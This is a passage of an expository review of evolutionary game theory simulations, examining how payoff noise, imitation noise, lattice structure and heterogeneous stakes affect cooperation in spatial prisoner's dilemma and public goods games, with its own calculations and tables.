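Without payoff noise, Perc's model has a threshold of r_c = 0.00634 and an exponent β of 0.58. Hauert and Szabó measured an exponent of 0.57 ± 0.03. With β = 0.58, halving the distance to the threshold cuts the share of cooperators by about a third. The share falls more and more steeply as r approaches r_c, but reaches zero without a jump.

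Many other systems on two-dimensional lattices have the same exponent, and physicists group them as the directed percolation class. The class is named after a model of fluid seeping through porous material in one direction, but an epidemic is easier to picture. Infected individuals pass a disease to their neighbours, recover, and can catch it again. If infection is too slow compared with recovery, the disease dies out and cannot return. Cooperation spreads like this disease when a defector copies a cooperating neighbour, and a cooperator "recovers" by becoming a defector.

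A state that a system can enter but never leave is an absorbing state. Adzhemyan, Hnatič and colleagues (2023), in *Field-theoretic Analysis of Directed Percolation*, list the conditions under which physicists expect this type of extinction:

- there is a single absorbing state;
- one positive quantity, such as the share of infected sites, describes the activity;
- interactions are short-ranged;
- there are no special features such as extra symmetries or permanent irregularities in the lattice.

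Nobody has proved that these conditions are sufficient, although the evidence for them is strong. Only a few experiments, in liquid crystals and flowing fluids, have measured the exponents. A lattice game has two absorbing states, all defectors and all cooperators, but close to r_c cooperators are so rare that in practice the population can reach only the all-defector state.

The exponent describes how cooperation collapses, but the position of the threshold depends on details of the model. Hauert and Szabó's threshold is more than three times Perc's, although the payoffs, the number of neighbours and K are the same. The obvious difference is that Perc updated all players at once, whereas Hauert and Szabó updated them one at a time.

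Simulations also become harder near the threshold, because the clusters take longer to settle and fluctuate more. Szabó and Fáth wrote in 2007 that accurately measuring a cooperator share of about 1 percent or less could take several weeks on a personal computer.

### Perc's simulations

In *Coherence resonance in a spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2006), Perc used individual payoff noise. In each interaction, each player received the payoff in the table plus a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each player then compared payoffs with a neighbour, and all players updated simultaneously under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1.

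(Szabó and Fáth's review describes the random numbers as lying between −σ and σ, which would make the noise weaker for the same σ. Perc's were Gaussian.)

Because the additions average zero, they favour neither strategy. Against any given opponent, a defector's expected payoff is still r higher than a cooperator's.

Perc's main example has r = 0.0065, about 2.5 percent above the noiseless threshold. Without payoff noise, cooperators die out at this value. With σ = 0.01 they make up 9.1 percent of the population, and with moderate noise of σ = 0.20 they become a clear majority, at 61.9 percent. At σ = 0.72 their share is down to 14.8 percent.

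The noise also raised the population's average payoff. In this game, two cooperators earn 2 between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 1, and two defectors earn nothing. On a lattice where everyone has four neighbours, the average payoff per player per game therefore equals the share of cooperators. At σ = 0.20 the population earned about 62 percent of what full cooperation would bring, whereas it earned nothing without noise. In the 2004 model, by contrast, the gain came mostly at the opponents' expense.

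The 9.1 percent is the least reliable of the three figures, because r = 0.0065 is so close to the noiseless threshold that small changes in the model or the length of a run can change it considerably. The 61.9 percent is too large to explain this way, so noise must have moved the threshold to a noticeably higher temptation.

### How far the rescue reaches

The peak in cooperation falls as r rises, so noise helps less when the temptation to defect is stronger. Perc argued that noise still supports cooperation at temptations well above the noiseless threshold, but these temptations are large only relative to that threshold and are all small in absolute terms.

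From the definition of r, the ratio of benefit to cost is

b/c = 1 + 1/r.

At Perc's noiseless threshold the benefit is about 159 times the cost, and at r = 0.0065 it is about 155 times. Even a temptation five times the threshold would require a benefit more than 30 times the cost. Hauert and Szabó compared their threshold, a benefit about 48 times the cost, with W. D. Hamilton's rule for cooperation among relatives. Under that rule, selection favors helping a sibling once the benefit is more than twice the cost, and helping a cousin once it is more than eight times the cost. They attributed much of the difference to the lattice players being unrelated.

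The contrast with the standard prisoner's dilemma is just as large. Rescaling Perc's game at r = 0.0065 so that mutual cooperation yields 3 and mutual defection yields 1 gives the exploiter 3.013 instead of 5, and the exploited cooperator 0.987 instead of 0. Defection is still the better choice in every game, but by only 0.013.

At σ = 0.20, the standard deviation of the noise is 31 times the temptation, so a player could hardly detect the advantage of defecting after only a handful of games. The simulations show that noise can rescue cooperation when the incentive to defect is tiny compared with the benefits of cooperating. They give no reason to expect a rescue in the standard game, where the gain from exploiting a cooperator is as large as the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

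### Coherence resonance

Perc called the effect coherence resonance, a term from the study of noisy physical systems. Pikovsky and Kurths (1997) introduced it in *Coherence Resonance in a Noise-Driven Excitable System* for a simple model of nerve pulses. Without noise, the model stays at rest. Small pushes from random noise have little effect, but a push above a certain size sets off a large pulse, after which the model returns to rest.

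The interval from one pulse to the next consists of the wait for noise to trigger a pulse and the duration of the pulse itself. Under weak noise, most of the interval is waiting, and the waits are very irregular, with a standard deviation about as large as their mean. Stronger noise shortens the waits until the pulse takes up most of the interval, and its duration varies much less. Very strong noise also disturbs the pulses, making the intervals irregular again. Pikovsky and Kurths measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, and found that it was lowest at a moderate noise level.

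Perc's version measures how well the system is doing by the share of cooperators instead of by regularity. Cooperation peaks at moderate noise, as regularity does in the nerve model, and no periodic signal drives either system. But cooperation can peak without anything on the lattice becoming more regular in time. Perc and Marhl later distinguished the two effects in *Evolutionary and dynamical coherence resonances in the pair approximated prisoner's dilemma game* (2006), calling the peak in cooperation "evolutionary" coherence resonance and the peak in regularity "dynamical" coherence resonance.

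*Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (Chen, Wu and Guan, 2025) simulates cooperators, defectors and empty sites on a lattice, in a shared environment that cooperators improve and defectors degrade. The noise is mutation, the chance that an offspring has the opposite strategy to its parent. From time to time in the simulations, cooperators formed tight clusters, the environment recovered and the population grew, until defectors invaded and the population shrank again.

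When the environment responded quickly, these bursts were most regular at an intermediate mutation rate, by two separate measures. Population size and environmental quality also peaked at intermediate rates, but the share of cooperators among the living rose with the mutation rate without peaking. A peak in regularity therefore does not imply a peak in cooperation, and there is no obvious reason to expect the reverse. Chen and colleagues described the earlier results on cooperator shares as only "analogous" to coherence resonance.

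### Why moderate noise might help

Perc's explanation relied on a comparison with systems near a bifurcation, a parameter value at which long-run behaviour changes qualitatively. For example, moderate noise can make a system oscillate when it is just short of the point where it would do so on its own, but too much noise obscures the oscillations. The corresponding point on the lattice is the extinction threshold for cooperators. At r = 0.0065, the population is just on the extinction side of this threshold, and noise would produce the mixture of cooperators and defectors that exists on the other side.

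The comparison does not explain why noise helps cooperators rather than harming them. Just below the threshold, cooperators survive without noise, so by the same reasoning noise might cause the extinction that occurs just above it. Noise can also restart an oscillation that has died down, whereas payoff noise has to prevent cooperators from going extinct in the first place. Close to the noiseless threshold, the mixture contains very few cooperators, so restoring that mixture would not by itself produce a share of 62 percent. Perc and Marhl said that the exact mechanism was not known in general.

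Against either a cooperator or a defector, a defector earns only r more than a cooperator would, while mutual cooperation yields 1 more than mutual defection. In *Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions*, Perc and Szolnoki proposed that moderate noise will often reverse the two small differences, which favour defectors, but rarely the large one, which favours cooperators, and that strong noise reverses all three.

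The size of each effect follows from the normal distribution. If two players in separate games receive independent additions, the difference between the additions has a standard deviation of σ√2. At r = 0.0065 this gives:

| σ | Exploiting a cooperator pays less than mutual cooperation | Mutual defection pays more than mutual cooperation | Share of cooperators in Perc's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
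| 0.01 | 32% of the time | practically never | 9.1% |
| 0.20 | 49% | 0.02% | 61.9% |
| 0.72 | 50% | 16% | 14.8% |

This argument fits the pattern but is incomplete. Noise reverses small payoff differences less than half the time at any σ, so it can weaken the defectors' advantage but never turn it into a disadvantage. The same reversals would occur in a large well-mixed population, where cooperators still die out. The rise in cooperation to 62 percent must therefore involve the clusters.

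The near-ties described earlier suggest how noise could help cooperators. Suppose each player adds up its four noisy payoffs, as players do without noise in Hauert and Szabó's model. The noise in the difference between two neighbours' totals then has a standard deviation of about 2.8σ. At r = 0.0065 and σ = 0, a defector copies a cooperator with equally many cooperating neighbours 43.5 percent of the time, and the cooperator copies the defector 56.5 percent of the time. At σ = 0.20 these figures become 48 and 52 percent, so the temptation to defect loses most of its effect. A player with one more cooperating neighbour than the other still comes out ahead in about 95 percent of comparisons, which preserves the advantage that clusters depend on.

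At σ = 0.72 the near-ties are almost exactly even, but having one more cooperating neighbour now fails to help in about 32 percent of comparisons. Clusters therefore lose much of their protection, while the temptation already had little influence. This calculation gives the right direction at each step, but it cannot predict the peak's position or height. The randomness does not have to come from the payoffs, since a larger K would also bring the near-ties closer to even.

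## Is noise in payoffs any different from noise in imitation?

If increasing K has the same effect as adding noise to payoffs, imitation noise may explain Perc's result. Simulations that vary only K help to check this.

### The best K on a square lattice

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, ran such simulations with a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and a defector earns b from a cooperator, where b is between 1 and 2. All other payoffs are zero or negligibly close to it. Players add up their payoffs from four neighbours and copy under the Fermi rule.

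For each K, cooperators die out when b exceeds a threshold. On the square lattice, this threshold is highest at a K of about 0.32. It falls to 1 as K approaches zero or becomes very large, so in both limits cooperators die out if there is any temptation to defect. For a fixed b below the peak, raising K from zero first allows cooperators to survive and later drives them out again.

Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, explain why cooperators fail when K is small. A cooperator next to a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most 3. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3b, which is slightly more. If players almost never make mistakes, this defector converts any cooperator that compares payoffs with it, and no cooperator can convert it.

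With b = 1.02, a defector with three cooperating neighbors earns 3.06. A cooperator earning 3 copies that defector 99.8 percent of the time at K = 0.01, but only 55 percent of the time at K = 0.3. Along a straight front, where cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 1.02, the larger K does cooperators little harm, because a defector still copies a cooperator across the front 99.9 percent of the time. At K = 2 this drops to 73 percent, and clusters of cooperators lose much of their advantage.

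In Wu and Holme's simulations, the share of cooperators peaked at a K of about 0.3. They also reversed the direction of copying, so that the randomly chosen player tried to impose its strategy on a neighbour instead of adopting the neighbour's. Cooperators then survived over a narrower range of K.

If K is infinite, payoffs have no influence, and a population that starts with half cooperators and half defectors stays that way on average. If K is large but finite, defectors still have the advantage on the square lattice but take a long time to win. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) reports that cooperation rose as K increased from 3 to 5 and then to 10. The paper's reputation rules may have caused this increase, but a slower decline in cooperation could look similar in a simulation that stops too early.

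### Why triangles matter

Szabó and his co-authors compared the square lattice with two other lattices on which each player has four neighbours. On the kagome lattice, triangles touch at their corners and each player belongs to two of them. The other lattice consists of groups of four players who are all neighbours, and each player has one more neighbour in a different group.

On the kagome lattice the threshold is highest at K = 0, where cooperators survive up to b = 3/2, and it falls steadily as K rises. The lattice of four-player groups contains more triangles than the kagome lattice but behaves almost exactly like the square lattice, so the number of triangles can't explain the difference. Szabó and colleagues suggested that the difference arises because overlapping triangles form a chain through the whole kagome lattice but not through the lattice of four-player groups.

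They found the kagome pattern on several other lattices with this property, including a square lattice on which players also interact with their diagonal neighbours. On cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles, cooperators died out as K approached zero. The rule remains a conjecture, and they noted one exception, a line on which players interact with their nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

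The value 3/2 comes from how strategies spread within a triangle. Suppose a cooperator has two cooperating neighbours in one of its triangles and two defecting neighbours in the other. The cooperator earns 2 and each defector earns b from it, so one of the defectors soon copies it. The remaining defector now has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, while the original cooperator has three and earns 3, so the defector cannot convert it if b is below 3/2. On a square lattice, a player's neighbours are never neighbours of each other, so clusters cannot grow this way.

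The threshold shows only whether any cooperators survive. Wu and Holme measured the share of cooperators and found that some imitation noise can increase it even on the kagome lattice. At a temptation of b = 1.04, the share was largest at a moderate noise level K. At somewhat higher temptations it had two peaks, one at zero noise and one at moderate noise, and at b = 1.2 only the peak at zero remained.

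### Games played in groups

The benefit of moderate imitation noise can also disappear when each game has more than two players. In a public goods game, each cooperator puts 1 into a common pot and defectors put in nothing. The pot is multiplied by some factor and split equally among the group, so players get back more than 1 from their own contribution only if the multiplier exceeds the group size.

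*Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) first studies this game played in pairs on a square lattice. Cooperators could then survive at the lowest multiplier when K was moderate, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When each player formed a group of five with its four neighbours and joined its neighbours' groups too, cooperators survived best as K approached zero. The same change occurred on the honeycomb lattice. On the triangular lattice, which already has overlapping triangles, cooperators did best at zero noise for both group sizes.

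Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to shared group membership. Two players who are not neighbours can belong to the same group and influence each other's payoffs, which has much the same effect as adding triangles to the lattice.

In *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) worked out the two extremes of imitation noise for a random network on which each player has four neighbours and earns a payoff only from its own group of five. Without imitation noise, cooperators survive once the multiplier exceeds 2.5. As the noise level K grows, the required multiplier rises towards 5.

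The upper value follows from the Fermi rule. When K is large, the probability of copying is approximately

1/2 − (S_i − S_j)/(4K).

The constant 1/2 describes random copying, which leaves the average share of cooperators unchanged. The second term makes cooperators spread if the multiplier is above 5 and decline if it is below 5. This threshold equals the group size, so the network does not help cooperators at such a large K. Takiguchi and Nemoto add that in a finite population or on a two-dimensional lattice, the outcome at this K depends more on the initial mix of strategies than on the multiplier.

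If payoff noise acts like a larger K, it should help cooperators in pairwise games on a square lattice. It should harm them on a kagome lattice when the temptation is high, and in group games when the multiplier is barely large enough for cooperators to survive.

### Converting payoff noise into K

The two kinds of noise are equivalent in one case. Suppose a player always copies a neighbour whose payoff appears higher, but random noise disturbs the payoff difference. If this noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, the Fermi rule gives the exact probability of copying, with K about 0.55 times the standard deviation of the noise. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, mention this interpretation of K and give Perc's payoff noise as an example of a disturbance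 it could represent.

Perc added Gaussian noise to the payoffs, on top of imitation noise of K = 0.1. A short calculation gives an estimate of the effective K, the value that would produce nearly the same copying probabilities with fixed payoffs. The estimate was made for this comparison and is not a published result.

If each player adds up four noisy payoffs, the noise in the difference between two players' totals has variance 8σ². The Fermi rule closely resembles the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, and the two have the same slope at zero if the normal distribution has variance 8K²/π. Adding the variances gives

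8K²/π + 8σ² = 8K_eff²/π,

and therefore

K_eff = √(K² + πσ²).

With K = 0.1, the effective K is 0.10 at σ = 0.01, 0.37 at σ = 0.20 and 1.28 at σ = 0.72. Of these noise levels, σ = 0.20 produced by far the most cooperation in Perc's simulations, and its effective K is close to the best value of 0.32 on the square lattice, which corresponds to σ = 0.17.

The comparison requires payoffs on the same scale. In both games, each player adds up four payoffs, and an additional cooperating neighbour raises the total by almost exactly 1. Converting Perc's payoffs to the scale of the 2005 simulations would change the 0.37 by less than 1 percent.

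But the games and update rules differ. In the 2005 game a defector gains an advantage only from its cooperating neighbours, whereas in Perc's game a cooperator also loses r to each defecting neighbour. Perc also updated all players at once, which may shift the best K, so the good agreement between 0.37 and 0.32 is somewhat fortunate.

The estimate works less well for very weak noise. At σ = 0.01 the effective K is only 1.6 percent higher than the original 0.1. This small rise could explain why some cooperators survived in Perc's simulation only if it raised the threshold by more than 2.5 percent. But that simulation result was the least reliable of the three.

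A direct test would be to run Perc's model with fixed payoffs and K = 0.37. If payoff noise acts only by raising K, about 62 percent of players should cooperate, as they did with σ = 0.20 and K = 0.1. Adding payoff noise when K is already above the value that maximizes cooperation should reduce cooperation.

### When payoffs vary without outside noise

Traulsen and colleagues suggested in 2006 that random variation in payoffs might raise the temperature of selection. They expected this equivalence to work best when the payoffs of players with the same strategy varied little.

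In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) studied a finite population in which each individual has a random number of interactions. Two individuals with the same strategy can therefore have different payoffs in the same game. They found that this variation weakens selection. A simple approximation describes the average effect, and they calculated corrections to it.

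An even simpler example, in which everyone in the well-mixed population plays only one game before comparing payoffs, shows why corrections are necessary. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, K = 0.5 and half the population cooperating, a cooperator copies a randomly chosen defector with a probability of 72 percent. If players compared their average payoffs instead, the probability would be 95 percent, and K would have to rise to about 1.6 to bring it down to 72 percent.

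Now suppose only 10 percent of the population cooperates. Playing a single game lowers the probability from 90 to 81 percent, which corresponds to a K of about 0.74. The effective K is smaller because most players meet a defector, so payoffs vary less. Because it changes with the share of cooperators, no single value can replace the payoff variation throughout. Perc's noise avoids this particular problem because σ is the same for every payoff.

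In a very large well-mixed population, neither symmetrically distributed payoff noise nor a larger K can stop the decline of cooperation, because neither can make the strategy with the lower average payoff more likely to spread.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The equivalence between payoff noise and a weaker intensity of selection depends on the curved shape of the Fermi rule. Under the local update rule, the probability of copying is linear in the payoff difference. Noise that averages zero therefore leaves the overall chance of copying unchanged, as long as it never pushes the probability below 0 or above 1. A weaker intensity of selection would change that chance.

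The curvature matters even without payoff noise. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that a copying rule that is not linear in the payoff difference, such as the Fermi rule, does not lead to the replicator equation in an infinite population. The Fermi rule's dynamics become similar to that equation only when K is large compared with payoff differences. In a different type of model, *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) found that the function converting payoffs into reproductive success can help decide which strategy prevails, even when selection is weak, so changing the shape of a rule is not always equivalent to changing its strength.

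Even with the Fermi rule, Gaussian payoff noise changes the shape slightly. The following probabilities are for a cooperator copying a neighbouring defector in Perc's game at r = 0.0065:

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff noise of σ = 0.20, with K = 0.1 | Fixed payoffs, with K = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the defector | 52% | 52% |
| One more than the defector | 5% | 7% |
| Two more than the defector | 0.04% | 0.5% |

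When two players' payoffs are nearly equal, Gaussian payoff noise and a larger K give the same imitation probabilities, but the larger K makes players copy much less successful neighbours more often. Payoff noise should therefore be slightly better for cooperators at the same effective K, because it protects their clusters more reliably. Non-Gaussian noise can change the shape of the imitation curve much more, especially if it has heavy tails.

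A more basic difference is that one random change to a payoff can affect several players' decisions, whereas imitation noise affects each decision separately. In Perc's simulations, all players update in the same round, so two neighbours may both compare themselves with a cooperator who happened to receive a large random addition to its payoff, and both are then more likely to copy that cooperator.

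The difference can be substantial. Suppose two players would each copy a particular neighbour with a probability of one half. If their decisions are independent, both copy it a quarter of the time. If payoff noise is the only source of chance, half of the variance in each comparison comes from the neighbour they share, and both copy it a third of the time. A lucky player is therefore more likely to be copied by several neighbours at once, which might help cooperators form clusters but might also help defectors break them up. The effective K does not include this effect, which would disappear if players updated one at a time and received new random payoffs before every comparison.

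How long the noise lasts also matters. When Kim and colleagues redrew the noise at every time step, they predicted the outcome by averaging the death probabilities over the random values, much as one averages over payoffs to calculate the effective K. This average does not apply to a site whose quality is permanently low. Likewise, a player whose payoff stays unusually high for many rounds can keep converting its neighbours, an effect that new, independent mistakes in imitation would not reproduce.

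Finally, a shock that raises the payoffs of all cooperators but not those of defectors shifts every comparison between the two strategies in favor of cooperators. Changing K, the noise in imitation, cannot do this.

### Static and dynamic noise

Perc and Marhl compared the two kinds of noise in *Evolutionary and dynamical coherence resonances in the pair approximated prisoner's dilemma game*. They replaced the lattice with equations that track how often each pair of strategies occurs between neighbours. With fixed payoffs, the share of cooperators was largest at an intermediate level of imitation noise, K, and they reported that payoff noise produced the same kind of peak. The peak became lower as the temptation increased.

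This supports the equivalence, but such equations are inaccurate for a square lattice when noise is weak. In the simplified game of Szabó and colleagues, the same approximation gives a survival threshold near b = 2 as K approaches zero, whereas simulations give 1. It also gives the same predictions for square and kagome lattices, which respond differently to imitation noise.

Perc and Marhl described imitation noise as "static" and payoff noise as dynamic. In their equations, changing the level of imitation noise, K, moves the population to a different steady state, where the share of cooperators stays constant, while payoff noise keeps that share fluctuating. They concluded that both kinds of noise can produce a peak in cooperation (evolutionary coherence resonance), but only payoff noise can produce a peak in regularity (dynamical coherence resonance).

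To find the second effect, Perc and Marhl added loners, who refuse to play and receive a fixed payoff of 0.3. Loners can replace defectors, cooperators can replace loners, and defectors can replace cooperators, so the population may cycle. In the equations without payoff noise, these cycles begin at r = 0.13. Perc and Marhl set r to 0.125, where the population would settle down without that noise, and K to 0.001. They then measured how long the fluctuations in the share of cooperators stayed correlated with their earlier values.

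This correlation time was longest at an intermediate σ, because moderate noise brought out the cycles that the population would have had at a slightly higher r. Average cooperation also had a slight peak at an intermediate σ. The model without loners has no such cycles, so it had only the peak in cooperation.

The distinction between static and dynamic noise depends partly on the equations, which describe an infinite lattice where independent mistakes average out. Payoff noise drawn separately for each player would also average out, and the share of cooperators would again settle down. The share fluctuates in these equations because each random draw affects a whole class of players at once. On a finite lattice, imitation noise causes fluctuations too. The regular cycles are therefore weak evidence that individual payoff noise differs from imitation noise.

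### Can imitation noise evolve?

If K describes how a player makes decisions, players can differ in K and copy it from one another. Szabó and colleagues tested this in 2009 by giving each player on the lattice its own K, usually between 0.001 and 2. When a player compared itself with a neighbour, it used its own K to calculate the probability of copying. It then copied the neighbour's strategy with this probability and, independently, the neighbour's K with the same probability.

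Eventually everyone had the same K, even where cooperators and defectors still coexisted. On the square lattice, the surviving K was close but not equal to the one that gave the most cooperation. On the kagome lattice, evolution favoured the lowest available K when the temptation b was above about 1.18, and a positive K could prevail when b was lower. If none of the initial values of K allowed cooperators to survive, only defectors remained and everyone earned zero, so payoffs no longer affected which K spread.

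This seems to conflict with the finding of Couto and colleagues that sensitivity to payoffs, the inverse of K, kept rising in most prisoner's dilemmas. But their population was well-mixed, so a noisy learner's extra cooperation benefited its opponents. On a lattice, players tend to share their strategy and their K with their neighbours, so a K that helps clusters of cooperators survive can raise the payoffs of the players who have it. This is probably why a positive K survived on the square lattice, but the models also differ in other ways. For instance, Couto and colleagues let players adjust their strategies for a long time before their sensitivity evolved, whereas strategies and K changed together on the lattice.

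Noisy learning can also be an advantage without a lattice. In the snowdrift game, the best choice is the opposite of the other player's, and each player prefers the outcome in which the other cooperates. Couto and colleagues found that a noisier learner more readily abandons the outcome it likes less, and its opponent then adjusts in its favour. In their main example, sensitivity stopped rising at about 5.6, which corresponds to a K of about 0.18. In some stag hunts, where both players do best by cooperating together but cooperating alone is costly, the population split into very noisy and very sensitive learners. Sensitivity also stopped rising at a finite value in a few prisoner's dilemmas in which exploiting a cooperator paid only slightly more than cooperating with one.

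External payoff noise cannot evolve in this way, because a player can copy a neighbour's tendency to make mistakes but not the random variation in that neighbour's payoff. Even when the two kinds of noise produce the same copying probabilities, only imitation noise can evolve to the level that gives players the highest payoff.

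## Which kinds of payoff noise help, and which do harm?

Perc obtained his 2006 result with Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for each player in each interaction. Later studies kept the noise in individual payoffs but changed its distribution, source or duration, or used another network or game. Several of these changes made the noise help cooperators more. In one game, noise helped or harmed cooperators depending on how rewarding cooperation was.

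### Rare large shocks

Perc later replaced Gaussian noise, step by step, with Lévy noise. Lévy distributions have heavy tails, so most draws are modest but a few are enormous, whereas Gaussian noise almost never produces a draw even several times the typical size. Gaussian noise promoted cooperation most, whatever the temptation to defect, and the benefit shrank steadily as large draws became more frequent.

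His explanation is based on how often noise reverses the order of two neighbours' payoffs. In his earlier game at r = 0.0065, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 1.987, and an adjacent defector who also has two earns 2.013. If noise adds 0.10 to the cooperator's payoff and takes 0.05 from the defector's, they appear to earn 2.087 and 1.963, and the defector will probably copy the cooperator. If the cooperator had three cooperating neighbours, it would earn 2.994, and noise of this size could not put it behind the defector.

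A calculation for this example shows why heavy tails are a disadvantage. It compares Gaussian noise with noise from the Cauchy distribution, a member of the Lévy family, and leaves out imitation noise.

| Noise in the difference between two totals | Reverses a defector's lead of 0.026 | Reverses a cooperator's lead of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.20 per payoff | 48% | 4% |
| Cauchy, same median size | 48% | 12% |
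| Cauchy, one third of that size | 44% | 4% |

At the same median size, Cauchy noise cancels the temptation to defect equally well but threatens clusters of cooperators almost three times as often. Weaker Cauchy noise leaves the clusters intact but cancels less of the defectors' advantage.

By this reasoning, Gaussian noise is best only within the Lévy family, where it is the limiting case with the thinnest tails. Noise with a fixed maximum size might do better. For example, if the random difference were spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, it would reverse the small lead 49 percent of the time and would never reverse the large one.

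Which noise helps more also depends on how players learn. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Lévy noise promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with reinforcement learning*, a paper that Perc co-wrote, found that Lévy noise promoted cooperation more than Gaussian noise did. Their players use Q-learning instead of copying others. Each player keeps a running estimate of what every action is worth, called a Q-value, and adjusts it after each payoff. One very large payoff can therefore influence many later choices, whereas in Perc's lattice game a new draw replaces it in the next round. Defecting players came to value cooperation well above defection under Lévy noise, but not under Gaussian noise or without noise. Q-learners can also return to cooperation when nobody around them cooperates, so cooperation is less at risk of dying out than it is among imitators.

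### Chaotic payoffs and shortcuts

Payoff variation can help cooperators even when it is not random. In *Chaos promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2006), Perc varied the payoffs with a spatially extended Lorenz system. The Lorenz system is a set of three deterministic equations, originally a simplified model of convection in air, whose solution never repeats and is unpredictable in the long run. In the extended version, many copies of the system cover the lattice and influence their neighbours.

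Chaotic variations of a suitable amplitude sustained cooperation over a wide range of payoffs where only defectors would otherwise survive, and could even make cooperators dominate permanently. Perc called chaotic payoff variation a stand-alone mechanism for cooperation in the spatial game because it required neither players who recognised one another nor a third strategy, such as the loners in his other models.

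The result doesn't show which property of chaos matters. Lorenz values are bounded, so they lack the extreme draws that make Lévy noise less helpful. They also change smoothly over time and are correlated across sites, so a player's luck may last for several rounds and extend to its neighbours. Shuffling the values across rounds and sites would test whether these correlations matter, because it would remove them but keep the distribution.

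Perc also tested payoff noise on small-world networks, which he made by replacing some of the lattice's links with shortcuts between distant players. He let the connections change slowly during the game. Cooperation was highest with a moderate share of shortcuts and a moderate amount of noise, a combination he called double resonance.

Zyga (2006), in *A 'prisoner's dilemma' for real-life situations*, quotes his explanation that shortcuts let cooperators support one another over long distances but also let defectors exploit a cluster from within as well as along its edge. In his account, large clusters can no longer form above some share of shortcuts.

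The payoffs of the lattice game illustrate the danger. Suppose every player still has four links, and a cooperator deep inside a cluster has a shortcut to a defector. The cooperator earns 3 − r. If the defector has no other cooperating neighbour, it earns 1 + r, and the cooperator is unlikely to copy it. But if the defector has two other cooperating neighbours, it earns 3 + 3r, and the cooperator may copy it, which brings defection into the middle of the cluster. Defectors with several cooperating neighbours become more common as shortcuts multiply.

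Perc gives accidents and fines as real-life examples of payoff noise, which Zyga also quotes, but they fit the model less well. Unlike the noise in Perc's 2006 simulations, both lower average payoffs, and fines may fall mainly on those who break the rules.

### Differences that last for life

Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, gave each player a random stake before the game began and never changed it. Stakes were never negative and averaged 1 across the population. In each game, the lower of the two players' stakes multiplied both payoffs. The game was again the simplified prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator yields a payoff of b. The square lattice had 90,000 players with four neighbours each, and K was 0.1.

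| Distribution of stakes | Cooperators survive up to | Average stake per game |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | b = 1.01 | 1 |
| Uniform | b = 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Exponential | b = 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Power law | b = 1.34 | 0.33 |

The thresholds come from the simulations. The average stakes follow from the three distributions and the rule that the lower stake counts. With unequal stakes, cooperators also took over the whole lattice under a broad range of conditions, which never happened when all stakes were equal.

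The power law, which has the heaviest tail of the three, helped cooperators most. But when Perc redrew the noise for every interaction, a heavy tail made the noise less beneficial. Lasting differences help cooperators by making some players more influential. Suppose a cooperator with a stake of 1.5 has three cooperating neighbours with stakes of 1 and one defecting neighbour with a stake of 0.5. The cooperator earns 3. The defector earns at most 0.5b per game, or 2b in total, even if all its neighbours cooperate, so it will tend to copy the cooperator as long as b is below 1.5. With equal stakes, a defector with three cooperating neighbours would earn more than the cooperator at any b above 1.

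When neighbours copy a high-ranking cooperator, they start cooperating with it and its payoff rises, but when they copy a high-ranking defector, it loses the cooperators it was exploiting and its payoff falls towards zero. This feedback works only if the same player stays on top for several rounds. If payoffs receive new noise each round, a lucky player attracts imitators once and loses its advantage in the next round.

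To test their explanation, Perc and Szolnoki gave neighbouring players similar stakes. The threshold fell almost linearly as the distance over which stakes were similar increased, until cooperators did only slightly better than with equal stakes. They argue that high-ranking players must be surrounded by followers, because a high-ranking defector next to other strong players can benefit from them and survive the loss of its victims.

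Diversity reduces the population's total payoff, although Perc and Szolnoki wrote that it adds nothing to the total because the random numbers average zero. The total falls because each game uses the lower of the two players' stakes. Under the power law, even full cooperation yields only a third of what it would with equal stakes. Dividing all payoffs by three at K = 0.1 has the same effect on copying as raising K to 0.3, which is close to the best value for a square lattice. Part of the improvement in cooperation may therefore come from more random copying.

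The test with similar neighbours does not separate the effect of inequality from that of a lower average stake, because similar stakes also bring the average stake per game back towards 1. A simulation in which every player has a stake of one third would show how much of the effect remains without inequality.

Yao and Chen (2014), in *Heterogeneous noise enhances spatial reciprocity*, gave noise to only a fixed share of the players on a square lattice. Cooperation rose with the share of noisy players and with the strength of their noise, without peaking at an intermediate level. Noisy cooperators tended to occupy the centres of clusters, and cooperators without noise the edges. In a run that started with one circular cluster of each type, the cluster without noise soon vanished and the noisy one grew. The pattern resembles that of social diversity, but the evidence is weak because the model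 is unclear. Taken literally, the published formula gives every player without noise a payoff of zero.

How long a payoff change lasts may matter mainly when cooperators depend on clusters that take time to build. Szolnoki and Perc (2019), in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, alternated the payoffs at regular intervals instead of drawing them at random. In some games, cooperators and defectors settle into a checkerboard, which forms quickly and needs no long-range order. When the payoffs alternated between two such games, the length of the intervals made no difference, and the level of cooperation was the average of the levels in the two games.

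### Site quality in a 2026 lattice model

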